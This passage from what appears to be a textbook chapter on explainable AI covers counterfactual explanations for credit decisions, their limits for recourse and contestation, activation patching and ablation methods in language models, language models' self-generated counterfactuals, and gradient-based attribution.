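Everyone therefore has some recourse. Only lowering x works below −0.75, so a(x) must be negative there, and only raising x works above 0.75, so a(x) must be positive there. If a(x) is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. At that point it gives no direction for recourse, although moving either way would work. a(x) can avoid 0 only by jumping from negative to positive, which would make it discontinuous.

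If the required gain is τ and people can move at most δ, the two limits become ±(δ² − τ)/(2δ). The argument holds whenever δ² ≥ τ. If δ² < τ, people near the middle have no recourse, and an explanation of 0 does them no harm.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example. A website accepts a profile picture only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's, and the score is the square of the difference. Someone whose face is exactly as bright as the wall behind them could fix the picture by making the wall lighter or darker. When they ran Integrated Gradients on such a picture, every pixel got 0. (One of the three had the idea while trying to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card.)

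Under mild conditions, the general theorem holds for any measure of a person's benefit that depends only on the scores before and after the change. For each such measure, there is at least one continuous model on which every attribution method fails. Some models, such as the lender's original formula, avoid the conflict, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most non-trivial models used in practice.

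Counterfactuals always point towards recourse if it exists, but they are not continuous, so a tiny change in the input can produce a very different counterfactual. Suppose a model with two features refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The closest counterfactual for someone at (0.01, 0) is (1, 0), while for someone at (−0.01, 0) it is (−1, 0). These two people have almost identical features, but their counterfactuals lie in opposite directions. At the exact centre, every point on the circle is equally close.

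Fokkema and colleagues consider four ways around the problem, and each has a cost:

- *Accept the jumps.* They happen only where two closest counterfactuals tie, and such points take up no area. But people near a tie can still see someone very similar receive very different advice, and for some models everyone is near one.
- *Use a simple model.* If every mixture of two approved applications would also be approved, there is exactly one closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, and it moves continuously. Adding a single squared feature can destroy this property.
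- *Explain with more abstract features.* "Increase the contrast" is stable advice for the photographer, even though "lighten the wall" isn't. The person then has to work out how to do it.
- *Return a set.* Someone at x = 0 would learn that both directions work. This makes continuity easier to achieve, but the person has to choose.

If a lender can't have both properties, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because advice that doesn't lead to approval defeats the purpose of recourse.

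### What a counterfactual can guarantee

A counterfactual usually has an unstated condition that everything else stays the same. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five kinds of counterfactual by what each guarantees, and the outing model has an example of each.

| What the explanation gives | Example | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the decision always requires | The beach always requires a hot day | No |
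| Values in this case that can't change without changing the decision | For a climber on a mild day, any other temperature rules out the mountain | No |
| Values that always prevent the decision | A mild day always rules out the beach | Yes |
| New values for this case that always prevent the decision | If the climber preferred reading, the mountain would be ruled out in any weather | No |
| New values that change the decision in this case | On a freezing day, a reader who preferred skiing would go to the mountain instead of the cinema | Yes |

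Amgoud and Cooper prove that all programs that search for the closest counterfactual return the kind in the last row, which has the weakest guarantee. For example, liking skiing changes the decision on a freezing day, but on a mild day the skier still goes to the cinema. Likewise, a loan applicant who makes the suggested change can still be rejected if something else in her application changes in the meantime.

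A stronger guarantee isn't always available. Amgoud and Cooper start from nine requirements and find seven combinations that no method can meet. Each combination includes the requirement to give at least one explanation for every case. A method that always does this can't also ensure that its explanations:

- aren't empty, and contain only values shared by every case with the same decision;
- contain only values from the case itself, and that replacing all of them with any other values would change the decision;
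- contain only new values, and that these would prevent the decision whatever the other features were;
- aren't empty, and contain only values from the case and only new ones;
- contain only values from the case, and change the decision when inserted into it;
- aren't empty, contain only values from the case, and are the same for everyone who gets that decision;
- aren't empty, contain only new values, and are the same for everyone who gets that decision.

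Some of these combinations are contradictory by definition, because no value can be both old and new, and inserting a value that is already there changes nothing. Others fail only for certain models. For example, suppose a lender asks two yes-or-no questions and refuses anyone whose two answers match. An applicant who answered no twice could get the loan by changing one answer to yes. But a yes to either question doesn't guarantee approval, because an applicant with two yeses is also refused. No set of new answers therefore gives her the guarantee in the third item. The last item also fails, because one refused applicant has two noes and another has two yeses, so no answer would be new to both.

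Amgoud and Cooper think that the kinds of explanation in the first two rows suit people best, when they exist, because they are short and cover many changes at once. But no such explanation exists for our original applicant. "If your income weren't 50, we would have approved you" is false, because an income of 45 would also lead to a refusal. For features measured in numbers, people usually need to know the direction and size of the change, so the explanation has to include the new values.

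### Offering several at once

One response to multiplicity is to give the applicant more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a varied set may often help more than the single closest one. A program that generates such a set needs a definition of "varied".

Artelt and colleagues count the features that two counterfactuals both change, and try to keep this number low. If one counterfactual changes only income, to 60, and another changes only debt, to 5, the count is zero, so the two are as different as possible by this measure. A counterfactual that changes income to 52 and debt to 6 shares one changed feature with each of them.

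The measure is useful in the example with 20 questions. If the lender must provide four counterfactuals with five changes each and no overlap, the four together will cover all 20 questions, so the lender can't leave out a question it would prefer not to mention.

Combining many counterfactuals can also reveal a cause. Artelt and colleagues simulated a faulty sensor in a water network with 29 pressure sensors. A program had reduced each set of 29 readings to a point on a two-dimensional chart, where the faulty readings appeared as an outlier. For each ordinary point, they found changes to the readings that would move the outlier there. When they added up the changes for each sensor, the faulty one had the largest total.

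DiCE, a program by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), builds variety into the objective. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ it minimises

average miss from the target + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. For two counterfactuals that are a distance d apart, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². This is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Counterfactuals can be far apart without being varied, though. If we divide changes in income by 20 and changes in debt by 4, as before, the income of 60 and the debt of 5 are 1.75 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.87. Incomes of 60 and 100, with the debt unchanged, are 2 apart, which gives 0.89. The second pair scores higher even though both of its counterfactuals only raise her income. The objective's second term penalizes an income of 100 because it is far from her own, but whether that penalty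 outweighs the gain in diversity depends on the weights.

A set of counterfactuals also reveals more about the model than a single one does. Barocas and colleagues warn that giving people many of them, or letting them experiment freely, may eventually allow someone to reconstruct the model. For the lender's original formula, two are enough. The applications (60, 10) and (50, 5) both lie on the decision boundary, so anyone who knows that the formula is linear can draw the line through them and work out whom the lender will approve. A lender that wants to protect its model therefore has a reason to give fewer explanations than the applicant could use.

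### Advice the applicant can follow

A program could instead rank the counterfactuals by how easily the applicant can make the changes. Barocas and colleagues identify four easily overlooked assumptions behind such advice.

A recommended change to a feature may not correspond to a clear action, though advocates of counterfactual explanations often assume it does. If a loan applicant is told to increase her income, she could ask for a raise, work longer hours or find a better-paid job. Suppose the lender also considers how long applicants have been in their current job. If she changes employers, her income rises but her time in the job falls to zero, so she may reach the recommended income and still be refused. If she waits for a raise, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the one recommended may be enough. She can't plan for this if the explanation mentions only income, so it may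 also need to include what she should not change.

Another assumption is that the spread of a feature in the data shows how hard it is to change. With this method, one lender might treat 5,000 dollars of income as equivalent to a year of employment, and a competitor with different customers might use 10,000 dollars. Neither figure measures how much money, time or effort the change would take for this applicant. If getting a raise of 5,000 dollars would take six months of hard work, and six more months in the job would also get her the loan, she would do better to wait. If she needs the money now and has another job offer, raising her income may be better.

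The advice also tends to leave out the rest of her life. A person who wants to change jobs for better health insurance shouldn't stay just to improve a credit application. A higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be the better option even if the program ranks it lower.

Finally, advocates tend to assume that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two possible results. A model might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have been there for five, so someone who overshoots the target would be worse off. Loan decisions can also have more than two results, because lenders set interest rates. A counterfactual may show the applicant how to get a loan at a high rate but not at a low one, and she may not realise that a lower rate was possible.

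Rankings based on the applicant's own circumstances would address some of this, but the lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. Asking her which changes she would consider is less intrusive, although people can't always list everything that limits them.

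The lender could also choose a counterfactual that leads to the interest rate most profitable for itself. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers have to their clients. They also call for research into how people use these explanations. Formulas for distance and diversity can't be used to predict how many counterfactuals a person can compare, or which ones she will act on.

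### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

Ranking changes by ease can hide an improper decision, just as comparing a woman only with approved women hid a 10-point deduction for her sex. Suppose the lender subtracts 30 from everyone instead of 40, and then another 10 from women. Our applicant still scores −10, and she would get the loan if she had an income of 60, had a debt of 5, or were a man. A program that considers only features she can change will never return the last of these, and she may spend a year paying off debt that she wouldn't have needed to pay off if the lender had treated her fairly.

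Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse means getting a better decision in future, and it assumes that the present one was acceptable. Contesting a decision means demanding that someone review or reverse it. The features that matter for a challenge, such as race, sex and age, are usually hard for people to change, so the two purposes call for different counterfactuals.

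They also argue that a counterfactual doesn't have to be the closest one to support a challenge. In their example, an employer's model would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change. It would also have accepted him if he were white. He should be able to rely on the second counterfactual, however distant it is by a given measure. Huang and Grote require that the changed feature be one the decision maker shouldn't use, and that the result depend on it robustly enough to justify a review. This is a weaker requirement than proving that the decision must be reversed.

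Some philosophers think the decision maker should give the explanation that best shows why it reached its decision. Huang and Grote don't think this is enough. Even if race wasn't the main reason for a refusal, a person has grounds to object if changing only their race would have changed the result.

Finding these counterfactuals can take many queries. A model might refuse a black woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. A check that changes one feature at a time would miss this. With three yes-or-no features that the employer shouldn't use, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

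Even a complete check can't detect a model that relies on a close substitute for race, such as a postcode. In other cases the counterfactual is only part of the argument. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. The counterfactual "He would have got an interview with a better test result" supports a challenge only with evidence that his condition lowered the result and didn't affect his work.

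Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debt. If the bank told her that a lower debt would have been enough, she might realize that hers was already lower and discover the mistake. But the counterfactual could just as well be a higher income. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

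Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The applicant could then ask what would have happened to a man with her income and debt. Because she chooses the counterfactual, it is harder for the lender to present only the ones that suit it. The limit helps protect the model and other people's data, but it makes her more likely to miss the question that matters. Case workers also cost money, so counterfactuals lose some of their appeal as a cheap, automatic form of explanation.

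Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what companies have to tell them, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough. It suggested that a company could provide this explanation by telling the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

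The Court didn't specify which changes a company has to consider or how many it has to report. It also didn't settle how much a company can withhold as a trade secret. In a dispute, the company has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

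## Reference prompts and replacement activations in language models

The methods described so far compare a model's outputs on two inputs. Researchers with access to the model's internal activations can compare those too. They do this mostly with language models, where the reference is a second piece of text.

A language model takes a text, the *prompt*, and scores every *token* (a word or part of a word) by how likely it is to come next. To compute these scores, the network first computes intermediate values, its *activations*, in components arranged in layers. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text, and *MLP layers* process the information at each position. When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a researcher may want to know which components supplied the name. Looking for the active components doesn't help, because every component outputs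 something on every prompt.

### Copying an activation between two runs

*Activation patching* locates the important components by comparing the prompt with a slightly different one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run a changed prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
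3. Run the changed prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the original prompt.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Paris", the component carries information that separates the two prompts. To measure how far the answer moves, take as the score the model's number for "Paris" minus its number for "Rome". Suppose the score is 3 on the original prompt, −1 on the changed prompt and 2 after patching. The share of the gap that the patch restores is

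(patched − changed) / (original − changed) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75 per cent. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and gets a map of the network.

These shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because each comes from a separate experiment. If two heads both carry the words "Eiffel Tower", restoring either one may be enough to bring back "Paris", in which case both get a high share. Other components have an effect only when they are restored together. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

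Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the changed prompt into the original run, and measure how much this damages the answer. Overwriting one of the two duplicate heads does little damage, because the other still carries the name. This makes each head look unimportant, unlike copying in the first direction.

Some researchers use the probability of "Paris" as the score instead of a difference between two answers. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because a probability can't fall below 0. In one of their experiments, the probability of the right answer was only 0.03 on the changed prompt. A component that works against the right answer could lower that probability by at most 0.03, so their test missed one such component. The difference between two answers has no such floor, and it isn't affected by a component that raises both answers equally.

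### What to put in a component's place

Researchers often want to know how much a component matters in general, rather than for one pair of prompts. They usually test this by ablation, which here means overwriting the component's activation and measuring how much worse the model does. The rest of the network still needs some value from that component, so researchers have to choose a replacement. Common choices are zero, the component's average over many prompts, its value on another prompt drawn at random (*resampling*), its value on a matched prompt, and a constant found by optimisation.

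Suppose a component outputs 5.2 on the prompt in question and 5.0 on average, and the rest of the network turns its output a into a score of 2a − 10. If the component's activation is not replaced, the score on this prompt is 0.4.

- With zero in its place, the score falls to −10, a change of 10.4.
- With the average, the score falls to 0, a change of 0.4.
- With a value of 4.7 from another prompt, the score falls to −0.6, a change of 1.0.

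The component is 26 times as important by the first measure as by the second. Most of the 10.4 comes from removing the 5.0 that the component outputs on a typical prompt, and only 0.4 comes from the difference between that output and its output on this prompt. Zero is an arbitrary reference value here, because the network could add 5 less to this signal at one point and 5 more at the next and still compute exactly the same scores. Zeroing would then change the score by only 0.4.

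The average can mislead too, because it may be a value that never occurs, like the 0.5 for home ownership. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half of all prompts and 1 on the other half, and the rest of the network uses only the square of that output, which is always 1. Replacing the output with its average, 0, changes the square to 0, so the component looks important even though it gives the rest of the network no information about the prompt.

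Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's output. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the prompt, the effect researchers want to measure. *Spoofing* is the harm the replacement itself does, either because the network now treats the prompt as a different one or because the new value is inconsistent with other components' outputs. To keep spoofing low, they use gradient descent to find the constant that changes the network's predictions least, on average, over the prompts of a given task, and replace the component's output with it. For the component that outputs −1 or 1, either value is the best constant, and the measured importance correctly drops to 0.

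They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimised constant. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each constant it might take, so at least one of those constants does no more damage than the random replacement. The proof covers zero, the average activation and a resampled value, but not a value from a matched prompt, because that value depends on the original prompt.

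### How far results have moved with the replacement

Much of the evidence comes from one small task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. They identified a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that they thought was responsible for the behaviour.

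Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping the key words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example, and adding random noise to the numbers that represent those words. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, earlier work with noise had found a clear peak in the MLP layers, around layer 16. With swapped words the peak was no longer prominent, and across several settings it was two to five times higher with noise. On the task with John and Mary, the two methods identified different attention heads. One head that Wang and colleagues had found helpful appeared harmful with noise.

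Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never encountered in training. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the final name gave 0.58 of their attention to the right one. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring a group of heads that normally steer this attention recovered the whole score after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, though, since swapping words gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

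Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. The network's output still favoured the right name, by 87 per cent of the usual margin. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes in method. Some versions gave scores above 100 per cent and others gave scores below 0. A score below 0 means the output favoured the wrong name. Resampling gave lower scores than averages. Replacing single connections instead of whole components gave much higher ones, and the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had actually claimed scored well over 100 per cent for a typical prompt. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a circuit can have a good average score and still fail to explain many prompts.

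Li and Janson replaced single components of GPT-2 Small and measured the damage to its performance on the same task. The matched prompts used random names in place of the original ones. The first column of figures gives the damage from the optimised constant as a percentage of the damage from each replacement, for the median component. The second gives the agreement between each replacement's ranking of the components and the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

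| Replacement | Optimised constant's damage, as a percentage of this one's | Agreement with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9 | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 100 | 0.907 |

The median component appears nine times as important under zeroing as under the optimised constant. The proof guarantees that the optimised constant does the least damage of the four replacements that ignore the prompt, so the low figures in the first column only measure the size of the gap. The 0.907 is more informative, at least for readers who already trust matched prompts.

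Li and Janson also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand with circuits that a program found. With the optimised constant, the best circuit of the same size did 29 per cent less damage than the handmade one. With the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the handmade one did 84 to 85 per cent less damage. Li and Janson conclude that the other replacements make good circuits look bad. This is plausible, but it assumes that the handmade circuit was nearly right.

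### A benchmark with fixed pairs of prompts

Results that depend this much on method are hard to compare, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that provides fixed changed versions of every prompt. It has four tasks: the John and Mary task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

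The table shows results for one method of finding circuits with three different replacements. The numbers measure how far the behaviour of circuits of various sizes departs from that of the full network, so 0 is a perfect match. Randomly chosen circuits score between 0.72 and 0.75 on these tasks.

| Model and task | Average | Matched prompt | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
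| Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Matched prompts also did better than averages with Llama-3.1, by 0.11 to 0.28 on the easy science questions and by 0.18 to 0.20 on the hard ones.

Mueller and colleagues say they expected this win for matched prompts, because the benchmark also uses matched prompts to score the circuits. They include one test without this problem, on a network that they trained to contain a known circuit for the task with John and Mary. This test scores how well a method ranks the right connections above the wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Averages scored 0.78, the optimised constant 0.77 and matched prompts 0.73. This is only one artificial network, but matched prompts lost their advantage where the scoring didn't favour them. The comparison also puts Li and Janson's method at a slight disadvantage, because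 they recommend choosing the constants and the circuit together, which Mueller and colleagues judged to need too much computation.

Patching needs a separate run for each connection, and a large model has a great many, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which takes only a few runs for the whole network. The method that did best overall on the benchmark improves these estimates with Integrated Gradients, using the changed prompt as the reference and five steps instead of one. For Qwen-2.5 on the task with John and Mary, this reduced the departure from 0.15 to 0.02. Exact patching did worse, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could run it only on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time poorly predicts what happens when many are missing at once.

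### The case for a matched prompt, and the reply

Replacing an activation with one from a matched prompt gives the network a value it computes for a real sentence, unlike zero or noise. The matched prompt also keeps features such as grammar and length the same, so a change in the answer must come from what differs between the two prompts. Lipton likewise held that the two cases in a good contrast should be similar, so that the relevant difference stands out.

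A well-chosen pair of prompts can even show what information a component carries. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is D, the fourth option. In the second prompt, the options are labelled P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is Q. A researcher copies an activation from the second prompt into the run on the first. If the component carries the position of the answer, the model should answer B, the second option of the first question. If it carries the letter, the model should answer Q. Replacing the activation with a single constant could not distinguish these two possibilities. Mueller and colleagues used pairs like this and found strong evidence that models work out the position first and then look up the letter.

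A matched prompt reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a short program instead of training it, so its workings are known. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information about the position, which is the same for every text. Replacing its value with one from another text, known as resampling, therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant. Zeroing it, however, breaks the calculation. Three programs for finding circuits had appeared to fail on this network because they used resampling, while the answer key listed the connections that matter under zeroing. When Miller and colleagues had all three rank individual connections and graded them with a key based on resampling, all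 three matched the key exactly.

The same applies to real models. To complete the sentence about John and Mary, a model must work out that a name comes next, and then which name. If both prompts call for a name, patching can only find the components for the second step. Zhang and Nanda accept this and argue that a head that raises every name equally shouldn't count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher, and suggest zeroing for anyone who wants to include the first step. Averages and optimised constants have the same limitation as patching if they come from prompts that all call for a name, because the constant can encode that a name comes next. In the example with the score of 2a − 10, the 5.0 may be this kind of shared information. Both results are then correct, since the 10.4 includes the shared part and the 0.4 leaves it out.

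The results also depend on what is changed in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three heads that copy the final name when they changed only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead. Mueller and colleagues add that putting a random new name in the changed prompt turns the task into choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

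For some behaviours, nobody can write a matched prompt. The two prompts usually have to line up token by token, and the changed one must lack only the information under study. For "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change 1812 to 1801, which makes nearly any ending acceptable. It is much less clear how to write a matched version of a request for a poem. Matched prompts seem better for explaining a contrast, such as why a model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", and an optimised constant seems better for ranking components over a whole task.

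### Counterfactual texts

A researcher picks a matched prompt by hand to study the network. A counterfactual text, like a counterfactual loan application, has to be found by search and is meant to show which words would have changed the result. If a model labels a film review negative, replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough to make the label positive.

The search is harder than for loan applications because words have no in-between values. A program can raise an income slightly, but it can't change the word "terrible" by a small amount, so it can't simply follow the gradient. Trying every substitution is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word review has about a million versions that differ in one word and about 475 billion that differ in two, and most of them aren't sensible English. Many programs therefore change only keywords and test each result, or have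 a second language model propose fluent rewrites.

Either approach can find a text that changes the label, but there are so many candidate texts that it can rarely show that no smaller change would work. What counts as "smaller" also depends on the distance measure, as it did with income and debt. Inserting "not" changes fewer words than paraphrasing a whole sentence, but it can reverse the meaning, which a paraphrase may preserve.

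### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A language model can also write the counterfactual. The user asks a question, gets an answer, and then asks the model to revise the question so that its answer would be different. This takes little compute and requires no access to the model's internals. But it is only a prediction that the revised question would change the answer, so someone has to enter that question in a new conversation to check.

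Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to change texts from six datasets so that the models' own answers would change. In one example, Llama-3.1 70B correctly solved a problem in which someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds and then doubles the total, which makes 16 pounds. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer was then 22, but the model answered 26 in a new conversation. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

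On school mathematics problems like this one, the models' counterfactuals produced the requested answer in 0 to 13 per cent of cases. The models did much better at reversing the tone of film reviews, which takes no exact calculation. Six of the seven succeeded in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, though the models often rewrote much of the review.

When the original conversation stayed in the model's context during the check, one Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0 to 86 per cent. The earlier conversation contains the requested answer, so the model may be repeating it. A check in the same conversation can therefore make a bad counterfactual appear to succeed.

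Few of these tests could show whether a model had made the *smallest* change that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using texts that describe only a few features, such as a person's age and education. Each of their three data sets has fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so they could ask a model about every one and find its closest counterfactual. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a house cost more than 1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

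When asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models almost always gave a valid one, in 97 per cent of cases on the income data. But they found the smallest change in only 2.9 per cent of cases across all three data sets, and were usually far from it. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals every time, but on the heart data it overshot the closest one by an average of half the data's full range. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest size the data allowed 46 per cent of the time.

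When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made changes that were too small. Validity on the income data fell to 36 per cent. The share of exact answers rose to 14.9 per cent across all data sets, and no model got above 32 per cent on any of them. For our loan applicant, the first kind of request might lead a model to advise earning 500 and owing nothing, which is correct but useless. The second might lead it to advise earning 55, and the lender would still refuse her.

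Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91 per cent of Llama-3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed every time, so unstable predictions weren't the cause for that model. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained to reason step by step could pick the closest of four houses at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B, one of these models, wrote before answering. In none did it try to predict its own answer to the revised question, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Telling it to make such predictions raised its validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

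Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. But among the seven models Mayne and colleagues tested, those with greater general ability didn't seem to do better, and the task gets harder with more features than the two to four they used.

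## Explaining without a search for a reference

The methods described so far need a second input, which somebody has to choose or a program has to find. Other methods skip this step by using the model's slope at the explained input, comparing two of the model's outputs, looking up a stored case, or identifying which parts of the input would have been enough for the decision. Each replaces the search with an assumption, and several still contain a reference.

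### The gradient at the input

The simplest of these methods computes the gradient of the model's score at the input. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), this typically takes one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The method requires access to the model's weights but no reference.

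The method assumes that the model's behaviour very close to the input explains the result. For every applicant, the gradient of the lender's formula is 1 for income and −2 for debt. This shows that a unit of debt matters twice as much as a unit of income, but not why the lender refused our applicant and approved her colleague. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, likewise distinguish between describing how the score varies around an input, which a gradient does, and explaining why the input got that score.

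The assumption fails where the score is flat, as it did for the score that stops rising at 1. The same can happen for our applicant if the lender converts the score f into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). For someone who scores 0, the probability is 0.5 and its gradient with respect to income is 0.25. For our applicant, who scores −10, the gradient is about 0.00005 with respect to income and about −0.00009 with respect to debt, so income and debt both get almost no credit. Integrated Gradients and expected gradients avoid this problem, but they need a reference.

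### Equally good models with different gradients

The gradient of a class score can also be arbitrary. Many classifiers compute one score per class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^fᵢ / Σ e^fⱼ. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels, but adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every score.

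Suppose the lender's program computes a score for approval, income − 2 × debt − 40, and a score for refusal, which is always 0, and picks the higher one. Adding 5 × debt to both scores changes the approval score to income + 3 × debt − 40. Every decision stays the same, but the gradient of the approval score with respect to debt changes from −2 to +3. An applicant who saw only that gradient might conclude that borrowing more would help her.

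Subtracting one score from the other solves this problem, since the difference still has a gradient of −2 for debt. Subtraction doesn't help when two models have nearly the same outputs but very different gradients. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000 × income) to the lender's formula changes the score by at most 0.01 but the gradient for income by up to 10. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas traces many reports of unreliable attributions to this kind of disagreement and recommends training models to be as smooth as possible.

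One way to do so is to add a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × (squared length of the gradient)

The ripple in the lender's score makes the penalty much larger and barely improves accuracy, so training removes the ripple. The penalty also helps determine the weights when the data fit several sets equally well. Suppose the lender's files record income twice, from payslips and from bank statements, and the two figures always agree. Weights of 1 and 0 give every real applicant the same score as weights of 5 and −4, but the squares of the first pair add up to 1 and those of the second pair to 41. The penalty is smallest for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, so training favors that pair.

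Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, apply this reasoning to images. Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, so most small changes to a real image make it unrealistic, while some produce another realistic image. A model's accuracy on real images depends only on its response to realistic changes, so training can remove its sensitivity to unrealistic ones without reducing that accuracy. They prove that, for very small random changes, the share of a model's sensitivity that comes from unrealistic directions equals the share of its squared gradient in those directions. A model that is insensitive to unrealistic changes therefore has a gradient that looks like a realistic change.

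Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with three kinds of smoothing, each at increasing strength. With little or no smoothing, the networks were more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. Moderate smoothing reduced sensitivity to unrealistic changes and left sensitivity to realistic ones about the same, and the networks' gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model trained on the same kind of image. With too much smoothing, the networks also stopped responding to realistic changes, and their accuracy fell steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why this kind of training works, and that the diffusion model is only a substitute for an ideal classifier.

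Smoothing requires the lender to replace its model, so it can't explain decisions the old one has already made. The new model may also be less accurate. When Srinivas and Fleuret used a related penalty on a set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy dropped from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. They also warn against trusting a gradient because it looks sensible, since its structure may reflect what the network has learned about how each class looks, which can differ from what it uses to tell the classes apart.

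### A root point for every neuron

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides the score among the features by working backwards through the network. It assigns the whole score to the output neuron as its *relevance*, divides this among the neurons that feed it, and divides each of their shares in the same way until it reaches the input. It needs one forward and one backward pass. Its inventors chose the rules for dividing the relevance mostly by trial and judgement, and Montavon and colleagues set out to derive them.

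Their starting point is Taylor's approximation of a function near a point r where the score is 0:

f(x) ≈ Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (r)

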